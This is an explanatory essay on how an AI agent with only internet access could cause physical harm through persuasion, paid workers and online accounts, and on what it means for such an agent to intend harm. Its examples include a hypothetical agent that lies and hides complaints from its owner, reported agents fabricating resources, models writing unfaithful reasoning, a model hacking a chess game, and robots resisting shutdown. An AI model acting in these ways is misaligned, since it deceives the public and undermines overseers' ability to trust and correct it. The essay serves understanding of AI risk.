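# How an AI could cause harm without wanting to: persuasion, paid work and online platforms

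## How could software with only an internet connection affect the physical world?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has indirect influence on the world when it causes events by changing what people believe, want or do for money. A program on a server cannot carry a chair or unlock a door, but it can write to someone who can, and it can pay that person. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, often raise this possibility in reply to people who think that a program without a body poses no physical danger. It is also now a practical matter, because companies connect AI systems to email, payment cards and social media accounts.

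### Models, agents and operators

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, explains how developers make one. They run huge quantities of data through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and adjust the strength of the connections between the units until the output fits the patterns in the data. Further training rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a computer can verify as correct. The finished model can answer a legal question or draft a letter, but it cannot send the letter on its own.

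An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, that takes a series of steps towards a goal. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding, and it runs as a loop. Suppose the task is to book a room. The scaffolding sends the model the instruction, a list of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a line in an agreed format, such as a web search for nearby rooms. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the record. The model then runs again on the longer record and may output an email to a venue.

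Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Their criteria included being able to work on a broad objective, such as "make money", and to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. The researchers note that ordinary chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on their output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. A footnote adds that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and don't imply human-like intention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a sharp rise in agent releases during 2025, accompanied by increasing autonomy, with no slowdown in early 2026.

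The operator is the person or company that sets an agent its task and gives it its tools. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that an agent can't be judged by its model alone, because its behavior also depends on the surrounding software, its environment and whoever delegated the task. They deliberately exclude from this scheme the people affected by the agent's actions, who may never have delegated anything to it. Indirect influence usually affects these people. Someone who opens an email from an agent, for example, did not choose the model, write the instruction or agree to take part.

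### The objection that software has no body

Many people find this hard to worry about. The LessWrong forum post *memetic judo 2 incorporal switches and levers compendium* describes an objection its author often hears, that a misaligned AI (one whose conduct conflicts with human intentions) is nothing to fear "as long as it doesn't even have a body". A related objection is that present systems have no intentions, so they couldn't be trying to hurt anyone.

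Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks and chairs the International AI Safety Report, addressed this question in June 2023 in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which answers an imagined sceptic. He argues that a system need not beat humans at everything to be dangerous, as long as the skills it has are sufficient. A system that mastered language but not robotics could use conversation to build a manipulative emotional bond with people, and "pay or influence them to act in the world" in very harmful ways. Bengio notes that some people are highly suggestible and believe conspiracy theories with a conviction out of all proportion to their evidence. He also thinks organised criminals would probably carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that an AI was paying. He made a similar point about politics in a statement to the US Senate, saying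 that a system that had practised persuasion on social media could sway opinion and destabilise democracies even if it lacked robotics skills or scientific knowledge.

Bengio's argument is about what is possible for systems far more capable than those of 2023, and it rests on reasoning rather than measurements. Only experiments can show how many people are suggestible and to what degree, and hiring a few people is far from causing a catastrophe. The remark about payment also concerns only criminals, whose trade discourages questions about the client. Still, other workers may not know that they are working for an AI either. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Missing documentation does not prove concealment, but it does mean that people cannot count on being told.

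*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, compares an AI on a server to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that a person can direct physical events without being present, but it somewhat overstates the AI's starting position. A jailed boss already has a reputation, loyal lieutenants and many people who fear him, while a new AI agent starts with none of these.

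Bengio thinks that keeping the system off the internet altogether, known as air gapping, might help but would not be enough. Somebody still has to talk to the system for it to be useful, and the system can influence that person. Air gapping also conflicts with how companies earn their money, which is by deploying systems widely.

Bengio argues that systems with goals already exist in a plain technical sense, because developers specify a goal whenever they train a system to maximise a reward, and users specify one whenever they type an instruction. He also argues that such systems could cause harm without having harm as their goal. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who points out that humans are driving gorillas towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing goals such as profit.

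In *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, Dominik Schlienger, a researcher at the University of the Arts Helsinki, argues that machines are extensions of human cognition and that calling them autonomous obscures what humans do. This objection has some merit, and the notion of an operator exists partly to keep the responsible human in view. But it concerns who should answer for an agent's actions. It doesn't change whether those actions can have physical effects, since an invitation gets people out of the house whether or not its author has a mind.

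### Words, money and accounts

In an invented example, the owner of a new bookshop has put out 60 chairs for an opening evening. She gives an AI agent an email account, the shop's social media login and a card with $300 on it, and her only instruction is to fill the seats. She is the operator, and filling the seats is the objective.

AI agents have twice organised in-person events in San Francisco. AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents with their own computers and internet access work on long tasks. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, four agents set out in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people met in a San Francisco park. A second group of agents, with newer models, organised another event in the city in June 2026.

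The cheapest way to fill a chair is persuasion, which means changing someone's belief or conduct through communication, whether fair or unfair. The bookshop's agent finds addresses of local reading groups and writes to them. A member reads the message, comes to believe that the evening will be worth the trip, and walks over on the night. The agent needs hardly any money, but it does need a way to reach the reader and some reason for the reader to trust the sender. Writing from the shop's own address supplies that reason.

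Software with only an internet connection lacks a good way to check the result of its actions in the physical world, because a reply is only more text. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* puts the sign-ups for the 2026 event at more than 70 and the guests at 15, though it includes an AI-written summary that AI Digest labels as possibly inaccurate. The agents could not see the room well, either. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different answers about what it was.

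The reader can refuse at every stage, by deleting the message, doubting it or staying at home, but that freedom protects them less if the message is false. In 2025 one of the Village agents, running on OpenAI's o3 model, made up a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people. The group spent four days looking for the list, even after humans had repeatedly told them it did not exist. Nobody gained anything from these inventions. If a similar one had gone into an invitation, the guests would have accepted it based on false information.

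An agent can use money to recruit people who wouldn't respond to an invitation. It posts a job description and a price on a task marketplace, a website where strangers take paid jobs. A worker accepts, does the job and sends proof, perhaps a photograph, and the agent releases the payment. The bookshop's agent might pay a student to hand out flyers at the station. Or it might spend the whole $300 paying 60 people $5 each to sit in the chairs, which would satisfy the instruction literally but do nothing for the shop. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues more generally that by hiring people, an agent can get anything done that a human body can do, such as driving a car or moving an object. Some marketplaces are built for agents to hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines one, RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026 with an interface for software clients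 and an escrow service, in which a third party holds the money during the job.

An agent needs more to pay someone for a task than to persuade them to do it. It needs money, a card or account in somebody's name, a job description clear enough for a stranger to follow, and proof of the work that it can assess. More people can also refuse. The worker can turn down the job, but can judge it only by what the description discloses. The marketplace can remove the listing, and the bank can block the card. A seller can also charge more than the agent can pay. In 2025, one of a group of agents with no money negotiated with a venue by email, then learned that it cost $7,500. For the 2026 event, a human organiser, Larissa Schiavo, signed the rental agreement.

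The operator can refuse too, if the product asks for approval first. Staufer and colleagues found that four browser agents, which operate web pages much as a person would, require the user's approval only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. With such an agent, the bookshop owner would have to approve $40 for flyers, but a misleading invitation could go out to 500 people without her approval. This safeguard protects the operator's money but does little for the people on the mailing list.

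An online account gives an agent a lasting identity, which lets it build an audience over weeks and deal with institutions. Institutions act on a correctly completed form, so the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone. The bookshop's agent lists the opening on an events site, and the site's software shows the listing to thousands of people nearby. The agent also asks the council for permission to put tables on the pavement, and a clerk processes the request like any other.

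In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes how she came to host the 2025 event. She had no part in it until the day before, when she saw a post from one of the agents and offered to help, mostly because it sounded interesting. Fifteen minutes later she had an email from the agent saying where in the park to be and when. The agent's account had a little over 400 followers, so it evidently didn't need a large audience to reach one curious person who lived nearby.

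An account mainly requires an identity that the platform will accept. This requirement repeatedly stopped the agents in 2025. Some sites wanted a phone number or personal identification, an invitation service blocked one agent at the text-message check, and most of the agents failed the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. Those were the models of mid-2025, and later models may not fail in the same ways. Once an account is open, the platform can still suspend it, and an institution can decline to respond, as the Oakland public library did when the agents emailed it. But a clerk can object to dealing with an AI only if she knows it is one, and six of the 30 agents in the Staufer and colleagues index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

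In practice these routes overlap, and a refusal on one seldom stops an agent, because a person can often supply what it lacks. When the Village agents could not telephone the library, a visitor to their chat offered to call, then noticed that the agents could book online. Other visitors coached them through the picture puzzles. Schiavo was physically present for the agents in 2025 and provided a signature in 2026. The agents did not have to deceive any of these people, or pay the 2025 volunteers. They got help by asking for it or because people could see that they were stuck.

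The operator's last resort is to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but two of the browser agents gave users no easy way to step in before a task had finished. Stopping an agent also does not recall emails it has already sent. Bengio and colleagues say agents carry more risk than chatbots partly because agents act on their own and people have less chance to intervene before a failure does damage.

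### What happened, and what it was for

Suppose the bookshop's agent announces that a famous novelist will sign books at the opening, though no novelist has agreed to come. Two hundred people arrive for 60 chairs, the crowd spills into the road, and a cyclist swerves into a parked van.

We can ask what the system was able to cause through people, and separately what, if anything, it was aiming at. Experiments, field trials and records of real incidents can help answer the first question, including how many readers saw the announcement, how many believed it and came, and whether the platform or the owner could have caught it in time. The second question is about why the announcement mentioned the novelist. The agent may have made the claim up, like the list of 93 names, or kept it because earlier posts with famous names drew more sign-ups, or the owner may have typed it in herself. The crowd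 in the road would be the same size in all three cases, so we have to look instead at the instruction, at what training rewarded, and at whether the agent drops the claim when it no longer helps to fill seats. Even then the answer need not be a simple yes or no, since harm can be a goal, a chosen means, or a side effect that the system did or did not foresee.

Everyday categories tend to blur the question of what a system aims to do with the question of what effects it has. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses a system to cause harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. The bookshop case fits neither category well, because the owner meant no harm and the agent did fill the seats. We can't infer from software's lack of intentions that it is harmless, or from the crowd in the road that the agent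 wanted it there.

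## What would it mean for an AI to intend harm?

Suppose the cyclist who swerved into the van outside the bookshop broke her wrist. Whether the agent intended her injury depends on what part, if any, the injury played in its decision to announce the novelist.

### Four grades of intent

Harm is the goal when the system chooses an action in order to hurt someone. The bookshop agent would fit this description if the owner had a grudge against the cyclist and told it to get her knocked off her bicycle. The agent would be working towards her injury, even though the malice was the owner's.

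Harm is a chosen means when an agent causes it because it helps to achieve something else. Suppose a café on the same street is holding a poetry reading that evening. The agent emails the café's guests, falsely telling them that the reading is cancelled, and invites them to the bookshop instead. Nobody told the agent to hurt the café, but it takes away the café's guests in order to fill the bookshop.

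A foreseen side effect doesn't help achieve the goal, but the system had a prediction of it available when it selected the action. For example, the agent's notes might estimate that 200 people will come and that the pavement holds 80, and the agent sends the announcement anyway. The overflow into the road is then a foreseen side effect, since it doesn't help fill the chairs. If the notes cover only the number of sign-ups, and nothing in the model's computation concerned the road, the broken wrist is an unforeseen side effect.

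The difference between a means and a foreseen side effect does not depend on how likely or how serious the harm is. An agent could be nearly certain that the collision will happen, and it would still be a side effect if it did nothing to help the agent reach its goal. One action can also have effects of different kinds. The readers' false belief about the novelist may be a means, their disappointment a foreseen side effect, and the broken wrist an unforeseen one. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the agent intended each outcome than whether it meant harm in general.

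### Harm as a comparison

We can decide whether someone was harmed without knowing any of this. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a standard philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo:

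harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U measures how well off the person is. The average is over the outcomes the default might have produced, given everything that did happen. Taking the maximum with zero counts only cases where the person would have done better under the default, so a gain in one case can't cancel a loss in another.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same, but the first treatment never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would have. Of the 20 patients in every 100 killed by the second, ten would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for the first.

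If the bookshop agent had issued an honest invitation, which we take as its default, the cyclist would have ridden home along a clear road, so the announcement harmed her. It also harmed any guest who crossed town to meet the novelist and went home annoyed, because that guest lost an evening. A guest who came for the novelist but had a lovely time anyway was not harmed on this measure, unless being deceived also counts as a loss in U.

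Whether an action counts as harm depends heavily on the default it is compared with, and choosing that default takes a moral judgement. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she is an acquaintance, the natural default is that she gives him nothing, so she has not harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so she has harmed him. Another difficulty arises if Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost them either way, so the simple comparison shows no harm. The researchers solve this by holding Eve's behaviour fixed and measuring only the direct effect of Alice's theft. The same method would apply if an operator argued that another company's agent would have sent the same false announcement.

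The formula has no term for intent. Richens and colleagues remark that the agent "could be entirely unaware of the user's preferences". Everyday judgements of harm may depend partly on intent. In one version of a puzzle that the researchers take from the philosophical literature, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which happens to stop Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two stories have the same causal structure, yet some philosophers hold that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. One obvious difference is that she shot him for his own sake. If that explains the verdict, people sometimes use "harm" for a mixture of what happened and why, which are easier to study separately.

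### A test for what an action was for

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for why an agent acted. An agent chose an action to bring about an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer that action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended the payout, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want the money even if the car were going to be destroyed without the fire, and so would still want to light it.

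For example, suppose the bookshop agent's score is the number of filled seats, and the false announcement fills all 60 while an honest invitation fills 25. We then guarantee one outcome at a time and recalculate the score for the honest invitation.

| Invitation | Outcome guaranteed in advance | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|
| False | None | 60 |
| Honest | None | 25 |
| Honest | Readers expect the novelist | 60 |
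| Honest | The cyclist hits the van | 25 |

An outcome passes the test if the alternative action would score at least as well as the action the agent took, were that outcome guaranteed. The honest invitation scores 60 if the readers' false belief is guaranteed, the same as the false announcement, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer the false announcement. This means the false belief was a means. The honest invitation still scores only 25 against 60 if the collision is guaranteed instead, so the collision was a side effect. Ward and colleagues also require the set of guaranteed outcomes to be as small as possible. Without that rule, we could guarantee both outcomes, reach 60, and wrongly conclude that the agent intended both.

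The test counts means as intended, as well as final goals. For a robot that fetches coffee, getting the beans, running the machine and stopping anyone from switching it off beforehand all pass, because each is a step towards the coffee. Side effects fail even when they are foreseen, as in Bob's case, where he knew about the car. Lawyers use the term "indirect intent" when a side effect is almost certain, but Ward and colleagues deliberately leave this out.

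Whether an agent intends harm also depends on what it believes. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in that way, because he didn't know who was in the road. So we have to apply the test to the world as the agent represents it, and a neural network's representation of the world is hard to inspect.

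For this reason the paper also offers a behavioural version, in which researchers change the situation and watch whether the system acts differently. This test has given a clear result in CoinRun, a simple video game. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program kept running to the end of the level, so reaching the coin had never been the reason for its moves. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

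The test is harder to apply to language models. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin, which suggests that its earlier answer was meant to get help to the patient. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him. Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have made the model give more weight to harmlessness. Researchers usually have to tell a language model that an outcome is guaranteed, and the words they use can change more than that one fact. These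 were also single demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models adapt as consistently as the theory assumes.

### Can a machine have intentions at all?

Some philosophers would object that the test only shows which outcomes a system's choices depend on, and that intending something takes more than that. Daniel Dennett thought it took very little more. His *True Believers* (1981) describes the "intentional stance", in which you treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, you might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook. Dennett argues that if this strategy reliably predicts a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires. On this view, an AI intends harm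 if treating harm as its aim is what predicts its behaviour, whether or not it feels anything. Experiments could then tell us whether an AI that caused harm wanted to.

A common objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that it attributes desires to too many things. Dennett himself applies it to thermostats, and even to lightning. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do from its design, without mentioning desires, but nobody can do that for a large language model, so the stance is more useful for predicting the model.

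A better objection is that language models may be too unstable to intend harm. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. They cite a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A separate program that read the model's internal activity could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein think it is still an open question whether models act consistently enough for goals to be the best explanation of their behaviour.

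Others hold that intention requires a mind and that language models don't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only the speaker's intention settles whether "a bat is stuck in the window" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They conclude that language models' sentences strictly mean nothing, because the models lack such intentions. *AI and World Models* (2026) denies that there are beliefs, feelings or intelligence inside a language model and describes it as dangerous to assume otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, reports an intermediate proposal that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, meaning that they have a range of options to choose from.

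If intention requires a mind that these systems lack, then they cause every harm without wanting to, and the bookshop agent did not even lie. But this answer is the same for all four grades. It implies that the agent that emptied the café and the agent that overlooked the road both intended nothing, though only the first is likely to do the same thing again whenever a rival event has guests it could draw away.

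On a third view, the intentions belong to the people who design and use the system. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs, at least current ones, are technologies that some people use in ways that affect others. The bookshop owner intended the deception if she typed in the novelist's name herself, but perhaps nobody did if she wrote only "fill the seats". In that case, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people involved took reasonable care. This view keeps responsibility with humans, but it doesn't help the owner predict what her agent will do.

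Ayres and Balkin also want the law, where necessary, to presume that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law could treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a legal person. So even people who deny that machines have intentions can find it useful to treat them as if they did. Even someone who rejects machine minds altogether can use Ward and colleagues' test to find out which outcomes steer a system's choices.

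### Does a model's written reasoning reveal why it acted?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it would be the easiest way to learn why the bookshop's agent mentioned the novelist. This works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what influenced the result.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic looked for any mention of the hint in the model's reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude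 and 19% for R1. Explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Often it contained a false justification for the wrong answer instead. A person reading it would have seen an honest mistake, even though the reward had plainly shaped the models' choices.

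Picking up a hint takes almost no reasoning, however, so a model has little need to write it down. For this reason, a commenter in an online discussion of the study objected that it reveals little about complicated plans, and Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed. Filling seats across two weeks of emails probably requires more written planning than answering a quiz. Still, when Anthropic trained Claude to rely more on its reasoning for hard maths and coding problems, faithfulness rose, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

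Those models are now old. In a newer study, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. According to a reader's comment posted with the paper, the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only about 28.6% of the time in their final answers. If that is right, an operator who sees only the final answers would miss most of these acknowledgements.

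In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of eleven leading models. In roughly a fifth of trials, the answer did not change, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. In those cases, the reasoning looked like a derivation but had not produced the answer.

Studies of agents are more relevant to the bookshop, because multiple-choice answers are not actions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play simulated poker and checked separately whether the stated decision followed from the reasoning and whether the action matched the decision. The action differed from the decision only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Decisions followed from the reasoning less reliably, and models sometimes misapplied rules they had just stated. So an agent's stated plan may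 be a good guide to its actions but a poorer guide to the reasons for them.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on a choice. A small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it pick a move at once. Across 1,276 decisions, its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. The model explicitly announced a choice in 753 of these decisions, and in 99.87% of those its preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model therefore wrote much of its reasoning after making the choice it appeared to be weighing. The reasoning still had an effect, because when the researchers transplanted text from a different decision,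 the model's choice tended to follow it.

If the bookshop agent's reasoning includes the sentence "a famous name will bring more people", the owner has some evidence that the deception was a means, but she learns very little if no such sentence appears. She can learn more by combining the reasoning with an experiment like Ward and colleagues'. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing whichever factor the agent called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Suppose the agent wrote that it was announcing the novelist because the novelist had confirmed. The owner can rerun the task with an email in the inbox in which the novelist declines. If the agent still announces the novelist, the confirmation was not the reason. The owner can then rerun the task with all 60 seats already booked. If the agent now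 leaves the novelist out of the announcement, it had been using the name to fill seats.

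## Why would a system with a harmless goal harm people?

The bookshop's agent had the harmless goal of filling 60 chairs for an evening about books, but it lied to achieve this, and a cyclist broke her wrist. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that we shouldn't expect a system to be harmless just because its goals are. A harmless goal can lead to harm in several ways, and preventing one often does nothing to prevent the others.

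### Values the objective leaves out

Suppose the agent has drafted three messages for a second event at the shop. The first is honest. The second exaggerates by calling a little-known poet "acclaimed". The third falsely says that only four seats remain and that booking closes at midnight, so some readers cancel other plans and pay for babysitters. In the table, the harm figures combine lost money and wasted evenings on a single invented scale. The last two columns show attendance minus w times harm, where w is a weight the owner chooses.

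| Message | Attendance | Harm | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Exaggerated | 55 | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| False urgency | 60 | 30 | 30 | −60 |

An agent that considers only attendance sends the message with the false urgency, which brings in five more guests than the exaggerated message but does 25 more units of harm. Few organisers would accept that trade, but the agent doesn't count the harm, so it has no reason to avoid it. As with the novelist, the false belief is a means to the goal, and the harm is a side effect.

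Russell (2014) makes the general point in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. The variables are connected, so sacrificing one that the objective ignores can improve one that it includes. The system will keep making that sacrifice as long as it brings even a small improvement. The bookshop's agent had only three drafts to choose from. With ten thousand, it might find one that brings 61 people and does 200 units of harm, and it would send that one.

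In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but then has to think of the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because our surroundings already partly reflect our preferences and disruptions tend to undo that. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turns the problem into a small test in which a program earns a reward for reaching a goal square. The evaluators separately deduct 5 points if the program leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where the box can't be moved again. The reward doesn't include these deductions, so the program has no reason to keep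 the box out of the corner.

The obvious remedy is to subtract harm from the score, multiplied by a weight w, the number of guests the owner would give up to avoid one unit of harm. The exaggerated message then beats false urgency when 55 − 5w > 60 − 30w, or w > 0.2. The honest message beats the exaggerated one when 40 > 55 − 5w, or w > 3. So even a small weight rules out the worst message, but with w at 1 the agent still exaggerates. If the owner wants honesty, she would do better to forbid false claims than to penalize them in the score. She also needs a way to measure harm, which is harder than counting guests at the door because few people will write to tell her they wasted an evening.

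A designer could instead penalise any large change to the world, which would cover harms that nobody had thought of. Amodei and colleagues explain that such a penalty is hard to define, because a robot that loses points for any departure from the starting state would also try to stop people from changing things. It is better to compare the result with that of a default action, as Richens and colleagues do, but the obvious default of doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Penalising change suits the bookshop even less, because the purpose of an invitation is to change what people do that evening.

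Russell says only that extreme values happen "often", and it is less clear that they happen when the goal is modest. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines an AI that makes widgets. If it has to make as many as possible, it gains by dominating the world's widget industry. If it has to make 15, and an efficient factory already makes about 15, it seems to have no reason to do anything drastic. But suppose its score falls with the square of the distance from 15. The expected loss is then

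(average output − 15)² + variance of output

where the variance measures how much the output fluctuates. Even with an average of exactly 15, the AI can reduce its loss by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. Similarly, honest invitations might fill 60 chairs on average but only 45 on a wet night, so the agent could still improve its score by pressing people to commit. The post goes on to a scenario in which the AI takes over the world to steady its output. That only makes sense for a system powerful enough to do so at little cost or risk. An agent with $300 would get most of the benefit from a few reminder emails.

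### Measures that come apart from what people wanted

The owner in the three-message example got a full room, but an operator may get even less of what they wanted if the objective is a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to measure. The bookshop owner wanted readers who would come back and buy books, but she asked for filled seats because she could count them. Paying sixty people to sit there would fill the seats without bringing in those readers.

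A full room is a fairly good sign of interest in books as long as nobody is trying to fill it by other means. Bengio describes this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that seemed good can stop being good once a system optimises for it. He also expects that a slight mismatch between the measure and what people intended will matter more as systems become more capable. An agent that can only write invitations will mostly fill the seats with people who like books, but one that can also hire people could pay them to attend.

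If the cleaning robot in Amodei and colleagues' paper is rewarded for seeing no mess, it could earn the reward by switching off its vision. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess program whose goal is to maximise the number in its record of games won. It can increase that number without playing. Something similar has since happened. In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his research organisation, Bengio mentions a model that was losing at chess and hacked the computer to make sure it won.

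Facebook had a similar problem with its users. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 online argument in which Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun thought it unremarkable for a company to find bad side effects and correct them.

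### Subgoals that help with almost any goal

An agent can also do harm while getting something that will help it later. Omohundro argued in his talk that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It can't play chess while it is off, and more resources would help it play better. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this reasoning, while some members of his audiences stood up red-faced to dispute it.

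In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that places no value on its own survival might still have this reason to survive. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people achieve many other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

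In the 2019 debate, Russell described a toy model in which a robot's only reward is for fetching coffee. A human will switch the robot off with probability p unless the robot first presses a button that switches off the human. The robot is certain to deliver the coffee if it presses the button, but has only a 1 − p chance if it doesn't. It therefore presses the button whenever p is above zero, even though it has no hatred or survival instinct. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that killing people is risky because others would retaliate. We can add this risk to the model as c, the probability that pressing the button loses the robot the coffee. Pressing then improves the robot's chance of delivering the coffee only if p is greater than c. Russell's conclusion is correct for his model, which assumes that c is zero.

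The disagreement is therefore partly about how often harmful steps are the best way to succeed. Alex Turner, who has tried to formalise the argument, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the debate realised this. He thinks they should have discussed how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to test the thesis for agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that these agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, as in the widget example, and towards keeping the desires they already have.

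Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the argument misunderstands intelligence. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), she points out that a person you send for coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources. This is a good reply to the most extreme scenarios, but people pursue smaller subgoals all the time, and some of those can hurt others. An agent with two weeks to fill a room has a reason to want a longer mailing list, the trust of local reading groups and continued access to the shop's account. It might befriend a group's secretary to get the members' addresses, or leave complaints out of its reports in case the owner withdraws its access. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* lists persuasion and deception among the ways a system could gain more control over its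 environment.

### Plain error

A system with the right objective can also cause harm if its beliefs are wrong. Amodei and colleagues put systems that learned from too little data, or from badly chosen data, in a separate category. A cleaning robot that is still learning might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and one that learned to clean in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

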